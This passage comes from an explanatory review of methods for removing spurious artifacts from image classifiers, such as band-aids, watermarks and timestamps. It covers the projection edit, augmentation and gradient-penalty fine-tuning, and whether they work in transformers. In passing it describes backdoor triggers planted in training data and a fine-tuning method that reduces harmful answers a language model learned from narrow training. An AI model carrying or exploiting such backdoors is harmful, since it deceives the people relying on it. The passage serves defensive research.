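The pattern direction was better whenever the team used pairs, but the last two rows show that it can lose its advantage without them. For EfficientNet-B0, the band-aid direction estimated from the dataset was almost perpendicular to the effect of pasting on a band-aid. All the corrections below use directions from pairs, so they show what the method can do when an engineer can paste the artifact onto clean pictures.

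To see which features overlap with $v$, Bareeva and colleagues measured how far 500 clean pictures lay along it. In ResNet18, clean class-1 birds lay far along the green-box direction. This is unsurprising, because the network had learned to associate the box with class 1 and so had little need to represent the two differently near its output. Among the skin pictures, those with pale skin or white patches lay far along the reflection direction, and either feature could matter for a diagnosis.

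The overlap was even stronger for EfficientNet-B0 on the ten-class bird data, where the cosines between the ten artifact directions and the average directions of the classes ranged from −0.80 to 0.90.

### The birds: a repair that is mostly the trigger

Reactive correction had its most impressive results on the two-class birds. The original ResNet18 correctly classified 98.8% of clean birds but only 12.1% of birds with a box. Editing every picture raised accuracy on birds with a box to 100% but lowered accuracy on clean birds to 40.1%. When Bareeva and colleagues edited only the pictures that met the artifact condition, accuracy was 97.6% on clean birds and 97.0% on birds with a box.

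The results of editing every picture are consistent with a network that always answers "class 0". The percentages fit a test set of 67 clean class-0 birds, 100 clean class-1 birds and 33 class-0 birds with a box. On that set, such a network would get 67 of the 167 clean birds right, or 40.1%, and all 33 birds with a box. The reported F1 scores also fit this explanation.

The edit seems to have made the network classify every bird as class 0, and the artifact condition limited this to birds with a box. The corrected network in effect answers class 0 whenever there is a box. It scores well because every bird with a box in the test belongs to class 0, but it would probably misclassify a class-1 bird with a box.

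ResNet18's clean accuracy stayed at 40.1% with the class condition, because the edit changed the prediction to class 0 for every bird that the network had predicted as class 1.

In VGG16, the edit sent every bird to class 1 instead. This is odd because the box was evidence for class 1, so cancelling it should push birds away from that class. The class condition then reran only birds already classified as class 1, so no answer changed. Accuracy stayed at 98.8% on clean birds and 27.3% on birds with a box. The artifact condition lowered accuracy on birds with a box to 3.0%. None of the conditions improved accuracy on birds with a box in EfficientNet-B0 either.

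Cancelling all ten artifacts in the ten-class dataset without a condition cut accuracy on clean birds from 93.3% to 3.6% in ResNet18, from 91.8% to 4.6% in VGG16 and from 86.6% to 10.7% in EfficientNet-B0. With both conditions required, accuracy was 93.3%, 91.8% and 83.4%, respectively. This is good evidence that a condition limits the loss of accuracy on clean pictures, but the test can't show whether the edit repairs the network, because no bird outside class 0 appears with the objects.

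Before the edit, EfficientNet-B0 recognised 97.0% of the class-0 birds that had the objects. With both conditions in place, it recognised 1.5% of them. Excluding pictures from the edit protected them, but the network failed on nearly all the pictures that were still edited.

### The skin lesions: a more useful gain

The skin pictures are a better test of repair because the team pasted a reflection onto test pictures from every class. The table shows percent accuracy on the clean pictures and on this poisoned set.

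| Network and test set | Original | Edit always | Class condition | Artifact condition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, clean | 83.3 | 61.0 | 83.3 | 83.0 | 83.0 |
| ResNet18, poisoned | 50.1 | 45.1 | 59.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 |
| VGG16, clean | 79.5 | 63.8 | 78.2 | 79.2 | 79.2 |
| VGG16, poisoned | 20.1 | 56.8 | 47.7 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0, clean | 85.3 | 51.5 | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.4 |
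| EfficientNet-B0, poisoned | 57.9 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 59.8 | 63.0 |

The class condition gives the best compromise. It improved accuracy on the poisoned pictures in all three networks, by between 8 and 28 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on clean pictures by at most 7. The artifact condition lowered clean accuracy less, but it also helped much less on the poisoned pictures, and in ResNet18 it slightly reduced accuracy on them.

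VGG16 did better on poisoned pictures when the edit was always on. Bareeva and colleagues point out that every picture in that set has the artifact, so a condition can only leave some of them unedited. However, the class condition had the higher F1 score on the same pictures (0.321 against 0.243), which suggests that it preserved more of the network's ability to recognise rare classes.

The permanent edit left EfficientNet-B0 with an accuracy of about 52% and an F1 score of 0.085. A network would get these scores by giving every picture the same answer, presumably the most common class. The class condition raised accuracy in EfficientNet-B0 but lowered F1 from 0.571 to 0.530, so accuracy alone overstates the gain.

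On the original test pictures that contain an artifact, EfficientNet-B0's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 58.9% with the class condition. Some drop is expected, since the artifact had been helping the network classify these pictures. Judging by the percentages, there were probably only 56 such pictures, but the drop is still too large to dismiss. Bareeva and colleagues acknowledge that editing only the artifact samples can still damage their valid features.

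### Wrong triggers and sudden jumps

If the trigger for a selective edit misses an artifact, the fault remains. If it fires on a clean picture, the edit does the damage that selective editing was meant to prevent.

On pictures held out from training, the SVMs had accuracies between 91.8% and 100% for the three skin artifacts. These figures somewhat overstate their reliability, because the sets contained up to five clean pictures for each artifact sample, so labelling every picture "clean" could score as much as 83%.

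The reflection detector for VGG16 scored 93.4%, yet it seems to have missed most of the pasted reflections. Editing every poisoned picture lowered the share of relevance on the reflection from 46.3% to 21.1%, while the artifact condition lowered it only to 38.6%, less than a third as much. The detector had learned from natural reflections, and the network may have represented the pasted ones differently because the team cut them out automatically with heatmaps. A detector could also miss an artifact that appears in a new form after deployment.

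False alarms matter most when the artifact is rare. Suppose 1% of pictures contain it, and the detector triggers the edit on 95% of those and on 5% of clean pictures. Among 10,000 pictures, 95 with the artifact and 495 without it would be edited. About five out of six edits would be on clean pictures, though editing 495 clean pictures is still far better than editing all 9,900.

The class condition needs no detector, but it misses cases where the artifact changes the probability without making the network predict the expected class. If a band-aid lowers the predicted probability of melanoma from 0.9 to 0.6, the network still predicts melanoma, so the edit does not run and a doctor who reads the probability sees a misleadingly low one.

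Both conditions also introduce a jump in the score. In the earlier two-class example, the original score is $a_1+2a_2-6$, the edited score is $2a_2-5$, and a positive score means class A. Suppose a detector triggers the edit when $a_1$ exceeds 5. At $(4.9, 1)$ the edit doesn't run, the score is 0.9, and the answer is A. At $(5.1, 1)$ the edit runs, the score is $-3$, and the answer is B. A slightly fainter watermark therefore changes the answer, even though the watermark has nothing to do with the class. The permanent edit would give $-3$ at both points.

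The size of the jump is $(w\cdot v)\big(v\cdot(a-z)\big)$, the change the edit makes to a linear score at the point where the trigger fires. The jump is largest when the network relies heavily on the artifact, which is also when the repair matters most. An engineer could avoid the jump by scaling the edit smoothly with the detector's output, though Bareeva and colleagues did not test this.

Under the class condition, however, a two-class network answers A only if both the original and the edited score are positive, so the correction can change an A to a B but never the reverse. The answers stay sensible where the original score crosses zero, but the final score jumps there. A picture with activations $(9,-1.6)$ has an original score of $-0.2$, so the edit doesn't run and the score stays the same. At $(9,-1.4)$ the original score is 0.2, so the edit runs and lowers it to $-7.8$. The second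 picture has slightly more valid evidence for A, yet the network's confidence in B is far higher.

### Making the artifact uninformative

Fine-tuning avoids triggers by changing the head itself. Anders and colleagues proposed a version called Augmentative Class Artifact Compensation, or A-ClArC, alongside the projection edit. During further training, an added step selects pictures at random from all classes and gives them the artifact, using

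$$a' = a - v\,\big(v\cdot(a-z^{+})\big),$$

where $z^{+}$ is the mean activation of the artifact samples. This is the projection edit with a different reference point, so it moves pictures to a typical artifact position instead of a typical clean one.

In the two-class example, the artifact samples average 9 along $v$, so the step moves the average class-B picture from $(1,0)$ to $(9,0)$, which the original classifier misclassifies as A. The picture is still labeled B, so training reduces the weight on the first activation. When Anders and colleagues did this with artificial points, the tilted boundary returned almost to where it would have been without the artifact.

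The step has to select pictures at random. If it moved every picture to position 9, the training data would no longer vary along $v$, and training would not push the head to reduce its weight along $v$.

Selecting half of the pictures makes the artifact nearly uninformative. Suppose one in eight class-A pictures and no class-B pictures initially had it. After the step, 56.25% of class-A pictures and 50% of class-B pictures have it. The artifact then raises the odds that a picture belongs to class A by only an eighth, whereas before the step it made class A certain.

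The layers below the added step must stay frozen during this training so that $v$ remains the artifact's direction. If they changed, the real artifact could move to another direction while the added step kept inserting $v$, and the head would learn to ignore the wrong direction.

### The results of augmentation

Fine-tuning on coloured MNIST, with the colour added directly to the pictures, worked almost perfectly. The original networks scored about 99% on realistic test sets, but some fell to 10% when every digit was coloured. After fine-tuning, all of them scored nearly as well on coloured digits as on realistic ones.

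The ImageNet results were less uniform. Anders and colleagues compared ten passes of this training with ten passes of ordinary training, using VGG16 and 100 classes. They first pasted artifacts directly into the training pictures. This clearly helped with a watermark of Chinese characters in the "carton" class and with the pattern overlaid on jigsaw puzzles. It helped slightly with the mannequin's head, and hardly at all with the rounded corners or the watermark on garbage trucks.

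The jigsaw pattern shows the limits of the approach. When every test picture had the pattern, the ordinarily trained network's accuracy collapsed, while the augmented one reached about 50%. It could hardly do better on some of these pictures, because many jigsaw puzzles have no other identifying feature.

They then mixed each selected picture's activations half and half with an artifact direction at layers 0, 4 and 10. The resulting network did as well as an ordinarily trained one on unaltered pictures and far better on pictures poisoned with the same direction. At the best layer, its accuracy on poisoned pictures came close to its accuracy on unaltered ones. That layer was the input for the jigsaw pattern and layer 10 for the mannequin's head.

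These poisoned scores are more informative than those for the projection edit, because the head had to learn to recover, whereas the projection edit guarantees recovery algebraically. They still don't prove that $v$ represents the artifact. In the "ocarina" class, accuracy on poisoned activations recovered well, but heatmaps showed that the network still used parts of the coloured pattern it was supposed to ignore. The heatmaps were much better for the other three artifacts. For example, in the jigsaw picture, relevance moved from the pasted puzzle pieces to the panda's head.

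### Penalising sensitivity directly

Dreyer and colleagues argue that augmentation can leave the network partly reliant on the spurious feature because it discourages that reliance only indirectly. Their alternative, Right Reason Class Artifact Compensation (RR-ClArC), measures how strongly the head responds to $v$ and penalises that response during training.

Let $f(a)$ be a class score computed by the head. The derivative $\nabla f(a)\cdot v$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activations move along $v$. The method adds the square of this number, times a strength $\lambda$, to the usual training loss:

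$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,\big(\nabla f(a)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

For a linear head with weights $w$, the derivative is $w\cdot v$, so the penalty is $\lambda(w\cdot v)^2$. As $\lambda$ grows, the penalty forces $w\cdot v$ towards zero, as the projection edit does, but training can also adjust the remaining weights to make better use of other features.

With several classes, the head outputs one score per class, and the method multiplies each score by a chosen number $m_i$ before adding them up. If $g_i$ is the derivative of class $i$'s score along $v$, the penalty becomes $\big(\sum_i m_i g_i\big)^2$. If every $m_i$ is 1, opposite effects can cancel. For example, if the artifact raises one score at a rate of 2 and lowers another at the same rate, the penalty is zero even though both scores depend on the artifact.

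The solution is to choose each $m_i$ as $+1$ or $-1$ at random for every picture. The products of different signs average to zero, so the average penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_i m_i g_i\Big)^2=\sum_i g_i^2,$$

which is 8 in this example and can reach zero only if every derivative does. Dreyer and colleagues found that random signs worked slightly better in VGG16.

An engineer can also set $m_i$ to 1 for one class and to 0 for all the others. The head then learns to ignore the artifact when it scores that class but can still use it for the others. For example, a plaster could stop counting towards "benign" but still count towards "bandage", without any trigger.

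The team tested this on ImageNet by adding a timestamp to pictures of "tench", a fish. They picked the 20 classes whose scores rose most when a timestamp appeared, such as "digital clock", "web site" and "scoreboard". In VGG16, augmentation and the projection edit both noticeably lowered accuracy on clean pictures of these classes, while the penalty restricted to "tench" left it almost unchanged. When they applied the penalty to every class, it lowered accuracy about as much as the other two methods did.

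In ResNet18, the projection edit raised accuracy on those classes. Dreyer and colleagues explain that the edit adds some of the artifact direction to any picture that starts below the reference point along $v$. This apparently helped the network recognise objects that resemble timestamps.

### The three methods side by side

Dreyer and colleagues compared the methods on four datasets. Three had the inserted artifacts from their comparison of directions: the brightened X-rays, the altered pixel values that encode a hidden message in ISIC, and the timestamp on ImageNet. To make the networks react more strongly to the timestamp, the team also stamped 0.1% of the pictures in all classes and relabelled them "tench", which adds a small backdoor. The fourth dataset, the CelebA face photographs, has a natural artifact: people with visible collars rarely have blonde hair, so networks learn to treat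 a collar as evidence against "blonde".

The team trained all the networks, including the unrepaired ones, for ten more passes, and all the methods used pattern directions at the last convolutional layer. The table gives accuracy in percent on pictures with the artifact. For CelebA these are unaltered photographs of people with collars, and for the other datasets the team added the artifact to test pictures.

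| Network and data | Unrepaired | Projection edit | A-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, bone age | 49.8 | 77.4 | 69.0 | 77.7 |
| VGG16, ISIC | 34.9 | 49.0 | 49.5 | 57.0 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 43.5 | 62.6 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| VGG16, CelebA | 82.8 | 60.8 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
| ResNet18, bone age | 46.3 | 70.7 | 57.4 | 74.2 |
| ResNet18, ISIC | 56.8 | 59.9 | 65.0 | 71.2 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 52.9 | 61.7 | 63.3 | 64.0 |
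| ResNet18, CelebA | 58.3 | 64.4 | 62.9 | 75.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, bone age | 44.3 | 35.1 | 54.2 | 70.3 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ISIC | 62.9 | 29.6 | 72.8 | 75.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0, ImageNet | 53.2 | 54.6 | 69.9 | 70.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CelebA | 58.3 | 55.0 | 60.6 | 77.6 |

The gradient penalty came first or tied for first in every row, but several of its leads over the runner-up are smaller than the measurement error, which is about 1 percentage point for most of the data and up to 3 for CelebA. The projection edit is sometimes good enough, since it matched the gradient penalty in VGG16 on bone age and ImageNet without any training designed to remove the artifact.

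In other cases, the projection edit sharply lowered accuracy on clean pictures, from 93.7% to 56.6% for VGG16 on CelebA and from 84.2% to 19.7% for EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC. The largest drop with the gradient penalty was 5.5 points, for EfficientNet-B0 on ISIC. Retraining the head therefore seems to prevent most of the damage from overlapping features, presumably because the head can learn to rely on other features.

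The team also compared these methods with an older one that penalizes the network for relying on marked pixels. It worked fairly well for collars and timestamps, which occupy a definite region. For the brightened X-rays, the marks had to cover the whole image, and VGG16's accuracy stayed at 49.8%.

The gradient penalty lengthened training by about 20% on average for VGG16, while augmentation added almost nothing. The penalty's strength, $\lambda$, also has to be tuned. Dreyer and colleagues tried values from 50 to $10^{12}$ and chose the best on validation pictures. Accuracy on pictures with the artifact rose with $\lambda$ up to a point and then fell, as the penalty began to stop the head from using valid features that overlap with $v$.

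### What each method guarantees

The projection edit gives the same output for $a$ and $a+sv$, for any picture and any $s$. Reactive correction does not guarantee this, because moving along $v$ can switch the trigger on or off. The gradient penalty is weaker still, since it only discourages sensitivity to $v$ at the activations that occur in training.

A small derivative at those points doesn't rule out a large response between them. Let $t$ be the position along $v$, and suppose clean pictures lie between 0 and 2 and artifact samples between 8 and 10. A head can use two ReLU units to compute

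$$\operatorname{ReLU}(t-3)-\operatorname{ReLU}(t-7).$$

This is 0 for every clean picture. It rises from 0 to 4 as the input goes from 3 to 7 and then stays at 4, so it is 4 for every artifact sample. The derivative is zero at every training point, and so is the penalty, even though the artifact raises the score by 4.

Augmentation would catch this fault because it moves clean pictures of every class to the artifact position, where the extra 4 points cause errors that training can correct. But it tests only the positions it inserts, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a much stronger or fainter artifact either.

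How much this matters depends on the head, the layers after the edited one. A linear head has the same derivative everywhere, so if the derivative is zero at one point, it is zero at every point. ResNet18's head is nearly linear because little more than an averaging step and one linear layer follow its last convolutional layer. VGG16 has three more layers of weights with ReLU units between them, which leaves more room for the output to change in ways that the derivative at one point doesn't show.

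The penalty greatly reduced sensitivity at the tested points but did not always eliminate it. For VGG16 on ISIC, the average size of the derivative along $v$ fell by 97%, compared with 42% for augmentation. Dreyer and colleagues report a reduction of only 22% for the projection edit, but this figure must describe the head without the edit, because the derivative through the edit is exactly zero.

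These guarantees concern only $v$, and a network can be insensitive to $v$ while still using the artifact. After training with the gradient penalty, EfficientNet-B0's sensitivity along the collar direction was zero to two decimal places, but collars still received 21.3% of the relevance in its heatmaps, down from 26.1% before the repair.

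## How does it compare with other repairs, and does it work in transformers?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the researchers who developed these methods. Delzer and Bender, who did not help develop the projection edit or the gradient penalty, compared both with three other repairs. They used small, strongly biased datasets, as medical datasets often are. The projection edit helped on every dataset, but a method Bender helped develop, which generates new training images, beat it on all but one.

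### Small datasets with the artifact in both classes

Delzer and Bender trained ResNet18 from scratch on five datasets, each with two classes.

| Dataset | What the network should use | Artifact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | The person's smile | Opacity of an added watermark |
| CelebA Blond | Hair colour | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of breast cancer in tissue | Colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
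| Follicles | Cell layers around an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle |

Every dataset except Follicles has two versions, each with 800 training pictures and 200 validation pictures. In the symmetric version, 98% of one class has the artifact, compared with 2% of the other. In the asymmetric version, half of one class has it, compared with 2% of the other. In both versions, each rare combination of class and artifact has only 8 training pictures and 2 validation pictures. Follicles is a real collection of 1,507 pictures and keeps its natural imbalance.

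The networks readily learned the artifacts. On symmetric Squares, the network classified 97.5% of the validation pictures correctly, but only 51.1% of a test set with the same number of pictures from each of the four groups. In the worst group, it classified 1.8% correctly.

When the artifact appears in both classes, cancelling a direction isn't enough, so Delzer and Bender applied the edit and then trained the head further. Their figures for the projection edit measure both steps together, so they don't show what the edit does alone.

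### The rival repairs

Last-layer reweighting, published as Deep Feature Reweighting, retrains only the network's last layer, using a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. It assumes that the earlier layers already detect the valid features and that the last layer gives them too little weight. For most of these datasets, the balanced set contained 32 pictures.

Group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO) retrains all the layers. It measures the loss separately for each group and gives more weight to groups with high loss. Since a large network can memorise eight pictures, the method also penalises large network weights heavily.

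Counterfactual knowledge distillation adds pictures to the training data. For each existing picture, a generative model makes a small, realistic change that flips the network's answer, and a teacher judges whether the correct class has changed too. For example, the network may switch from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became bolder. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, so the method adds the altered picture to the training data with the label "not smiling". If the mouth changed instead, the method discards the picture. The added pictures mostly belong to the rare groups, and retraining the last layer on the enlarged dataset weakens the network's reliance on the artifact.

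This approach doesn't need artifact labels. It can also create combinations that a dataset lacks completely, such as a malignant lesion with a band-aid. However, it needs a lot of computation and a teacher who can judge thousands of generated pictures.

### Results with correct artifact labels

Each cell in the table gives the average of the four groups' accuracies and the accuracy in the worst group, both as percentages. The last row averages the nine rows above it.

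| Dataset | Uncorrected | Projection edit | Gradient penalty | Counterfactual distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
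| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Average | 64.7 / 22.3 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

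Unlike the gradient penalty and counterfactual distillation, the projection edit raised both figures on every dataset. But it often left much of the fault uncorrected. On asymmetric Smiling, for example, the network still misclassified about six out of seven pictures in the worst group.

Across the nine datasets, last-layer reweighting averaged 68.8% accuracy overall and 35.8% in the worst group, while Group DRO averaged 71.3% and 48.4%. The projection edit beat Group DRO on average accuracy but not in the worst group, where a repair matters most. On Squares, however, the edit improved results on the rare groups without worsening them on the common ones, whereas Group DRO reduced the network's confidence on the common groups and sometimes its accuracy.

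The edit helped least on the Blond datasets. Gender shows in many features, such as beards, make-up and jaw shape, so a single direction may capture it poorly. Counterfactual distillation was the only method that clearly raised average accuracy on these datasets.

The results only partly support the advice to remove simple artifacts early and complex ones late. For the background brightness in Squares, the edit worked best right after the first convolutional layer, which fits the advice. But for gender, the deepest layers were among the worst places for the edit. The best was layer 4 of 12 in the symmetric version and layer 6 in the asymmetric one, even though both versions had the same kind of pictures and artifact.

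The projection edit's clearest advantage is its speed. Computing the pattern direction took seconds, and training the head afterwards usually took one or two minutes. The gradient penalty sometimes needed more than 200 passes through the data, compared with at most 25 for the projection edit. Small changes to the gradient penalty's settings could also change the result drastically.

### How much the ranking depends on the test

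Counterfactual distillation probably ranks a little higher than it should. In place of a human expert, Delzer and Bender used a second network as its teacher, which they had trained on a version of the data without the bias. This gave the method information the others lacked. On the other hand, they tuned the projection edit and the gradient penalty extensively, but mostly used default settings for counterfactual distillation. When it failed on asymmetric Camelyon17, they couldn't work out why, partly because judging generated tissue images takes expert knowledge.

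Last-layer reweighting had an unusually hard test. Its developers recommend retraining on pictures the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender reused training pictures so that every method had the same data. In most cases, the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, so there was almost no error to learn from. On Follicles, where the balanced set had 372 pictures and the network classified only 81.6% of them correctly, the method came second.

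Even with suitable data, last-layer reweighting has a limit. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) trace it to a standard step in convolutional networks, many of which average each feature map over all positions in the image before the last layer. If one map responds to an artifact in one place and to the object in another, the average mixes the two responses, and the last layer can only raise or lower the mixture.

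Chew and Wang tested this on pictures that join a handwritten digit (the artifact) to a photograph (the valid evidence). They swapped in the digit or the photograph from another picture and measured how much the network's output changed. In the uncorrected network, the photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total effect, and last-layer reweighting raised its share to 81.6%. They then replaced the averaging with a small module trained to select which positions to count, which raised the share to 95.2%, compared with 95.6% for a network trained on data without the bias. Their module suits artifacts that occupy their own part of the picture, and would help less with a colour cast, which covers the whole picture.

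The most serious weakness of Delzer and Bender's comparison is how few validation pictures they had for choosing settings. With two pictures in a rare group, one mistake changes that group's accuracy by 50 points and the average over the four groups by 12.5. The projection edit has roughly 150 combinations of layer, class and type of direction to choose from. If each combination gave a network that classifies 30% of a rare group correctly, each network would have a 9% chance of getting both validation pictures right, so about 14 of the 150 would get both right by luck.

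This seems to have happened on Follicles, although its validation set was less extreme. The chosen edit used a classifier direction and scored 76.6% on the test set. With the pattern direction and all other settings unchanged, it would have scored 81.1%. The table therefore shows how well each method works when an engineer has to choose its settings from very little data, and the method's best performance may be much better.

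### When the labels come from heatmaps

Delzer and Bender repeated the comparison with artifact labels from SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, they couldn't obtain usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they drew the clusters by hand on two-dimensional maps of the heatmaps.

SpRAy sometimes found a different artifact from the intended one. In Camelyon17, it grouped pictures that had a black bar across them, and in Blond, it grouped faces by background colour. Both features may have been correlated with the class by chance in such small samples. These discoveries would be useful to an engineer who doesn't yet know what is wrong with a network, but they don't help label the artifact under study.

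On the five datasets with usable labels, the projection edit's average accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 77.6% when it used correct labels and 63.7% without any repair. It raised average accuracy on all five, even where many labels were wrong. In the asymmetric version of Camelyon17, however, accuracy fell from 42.1% to 32.2% in the worst group, which the repair was meant to help.

The gradient penalty was less reliable with these labels. On Follicles, its average accuracy was 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. Delzer and Bender suspect that the problem was more the selection of settings than the direction itself, because on symmetric Smiling one of the rejected settings would have worked about as well as the best setting with correct labels.

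### A case where the edit nearly erased the class

In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report much worse results. They blended a logo into half the pictures in one CIFAR-10 class and 60% of those in one ImageNet class, and trained ResNet18 on each dataset. They also trained a larger network on ISIC, with the coloured patches as the artifact.

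Their own method uses a picture with the artifact and a cleaned copy of the same picture. It picks the layer that seems most responsible for the difference in the network's output and changes that layer's weights, so that the picture with the artifact produces nearly the same activations as the clean copy. If $W$ is the layer's weight matrix, the change has the form

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k)^{T},$$

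where $k$ is the layer's input for the picture with the artifact, $C$ describes how the layer's usual inputs vary together, and $\Lambda$ is the correction to its output. For any other input $x$, the output changes by $\Lambda$ times the number $(C^{-1}k)\cdot x$, so an input for which this number is zero keeps its old output. Like LEACE, the method measures along one direction and corrects along another.

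The table gives accuracy on the affected class, first for pictures without the artifact and then for pictures with it. A network that ignores the artifact should score about the same on both. (For ISIC, Yang and colleagues did not report the projection edit.)

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 94.4 / 100.0 | 81.3 / 91.7 | 61.5 / 87.5 |
| Projection edit | 16.9 / 17.1 | 8.3 / 10.9 | – |
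| A-ClArC | 76.8 / 79.3 | 75.7 / 82.3 | 54.5 / 59.5 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 94.3 / 94.4 | 81.3 / 83.3 | 61.0 / 62.5 |

A-ClArC, which trains the head on activations with the artifact added, reduced the gap in all three cases but also lowered accuracy on the clean pictures. The projection edit almost closed the gap on CIFAR-10, but only because the network had nearly stopped recognising the class, so a small gap by itself is not evidence of a good repair.

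The damage on ImageNet extended beyond the affected class. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 69.0% to 66.8%, but misclassifying every image in one of the 1,000 classes would lower it by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The edit did far better when Yang and colleagues used the logo as a backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the share of triggered pictures that the network assigned to the attacker's target class from 99.9% to 6.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 93.7% to 90.0%. The edit may work better here because the direction contains less of the target class's features. A backdoor trigger appears on pictures of many classes, so the network can learn it separately from those features, whereas the artifact always appeared alongside them.

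Yang and colleagues gave the projection edit and A-ClArC only 20 cleaned pictures, and were comparing them with their own method. But Dreyer and colleagues saw an equally severe collapse with EfficientNet-B0 on skin lesions. Delzer and Bender's networks didn't collapse in this way, perhaps because training the head after the edit let it adjust to the missing direction.

### What changes in a transformer

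All the networks in these comparisons were convolutional, but many newer image models and nearly all large language models are transformers. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each patch by an activation vector, called a token. It usually adds another token that collects information about the whole picture. Each layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

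Transformers usually replace ReLU with a smooth function such as GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. An artifact that raises a GELU unit's input by 1 raises its output by 0.16 if the input starts at $-1$, by 0.84 if it starts at 0, and by 1.11 if it starts at 1. The network therefore no longer has regions in which it computes one fixed weighted sum, so the argument that the edit transfers from linear models because networks are piecewise-linear holds only approximately.

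The edit's basic guarantee, that a shift along $v$ leaves the output unchanged, holds for smooth layers too. The earlier comparisons included EfficientNet-B0, which also uses smooth units. The projection edit often did badly on that network, but EfficientNet-B0 differs from VGG16 and ResNet18 in so many other ways that the smooth units may have nothing to do with the poor results.

The more important difference is how the layers pass on information. In VGG16, each layer replaces the previous layer's activations. In a transformer, each step reads a token's vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes it as a communication channel that every step reads from and writes to.

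Suppose we apply the edit to a token after layer $l$. If $m_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to that token, its position along $v$ at the last layer $L$ is

$$v\cdot x_L = v\cdot z + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} v\cdot m_k.$$

The edit fixes only the first term. Any later layer that can still detect the artifact can write it back along $v$, and the layers after that will read it as they did before the edit.

For example, suppose a patch with a watermark has position 5 along $v$ and the token for the whole picture has position 1. An engineer sets only the whole-picture token's position to 0. If attention in the next layer then adds half of the patch's vector to that token, its position rises to 2.5, which is higher than the original 1.

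Editing every token prevents this failure. If the artifact shifts every token exactly along $v$, the edit leaves no trace of it for later layers to use. In practice the direction is never exact, and the artifact may exist in the early layers only as edges and colours, which a later layer combines into something like "watermark". An edit at an early layer would then remove little, because the network hasn't yet computed the signal that $v$ describes.

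A convolutional network can also rebuild an artifact from what an edit leaves behind, and ResNets have shortcuts that add each block's input to its output. Transformers differ in degree, because a direction in the residual stream can keep much the same meaning over many layers, so a rebuilt signal ends up in a direction that later layers already use.

The residual replacement study identified features in the stream that contributed to a class score, neutralised them at one layer, and measured how far the selected features in later layers weakened. In a standard vision transformer, the later features lost 54.5% of their activation on average, and two other vision transformers gave almost the same figure. The later features may also have depended on evidence that the researchers hadn't selected, but the result suggests that one edit in the middle of the network may not be enough to remove an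 artifact.

An engineer can repeat the edit after every layer, estimating a separate direction for each. This makes later layers less likely to restore the artifact, but each additional edit can remove useful features. For instance, removing part-of-speech information from every layer of LLaMA 7B more than doubled its prediction loss, even with LEACE.

### Cancelling directions in transformers

There is some direct evidence that the approach carries over to transformers. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues combined tools for finding artifacts with several correction methods and applied them to four medical datasets. They report reducing the reliance on artifacts in VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. This is encouraging, but it comes from the group that developed the ClArC methods, and because it is evidence for a whole set of tools, it doesn't establish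 how well the projection edit alone works in a transformer.

In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (2025), Casademunt, Juang and colleagues applied the same kind of projection to language models to stop them from learning an unwanted pattern during further training. They looked for directions that represented the unwanted concept, cancelled them throughout the training, and then used the trained model without the projection. In one of three tasks, training on a narrow set of examples made the model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Their method reduced these answers about tenfold without hurting performance on the task itself.

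It's easiest to see why this works in a linear head with weights $w$. Training adds multiples of the head's input activations to $w$. If the projection removes every activation's component along $v$, these updates have no component along $v$ either, so $w\cdot v$ doesn't change. The head therefore can't learn to use the concept, however well the concept predicts the training labels.

Concept ablation fine-tuning doesn't remove a reliance the head already has. If $w\cdot v$ was 3 before training, it is still 3 afterwards, so removing the projection brings the fault back. The method therefore suits an engineer who knows about the artifact before training. If the network has already learned to rely on the artifact, the engineer has to keep the projection in place or use a method that changes $w\cdot v$, such as the gradient penalty.

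### Removing a learned feature instead of a labelled direction

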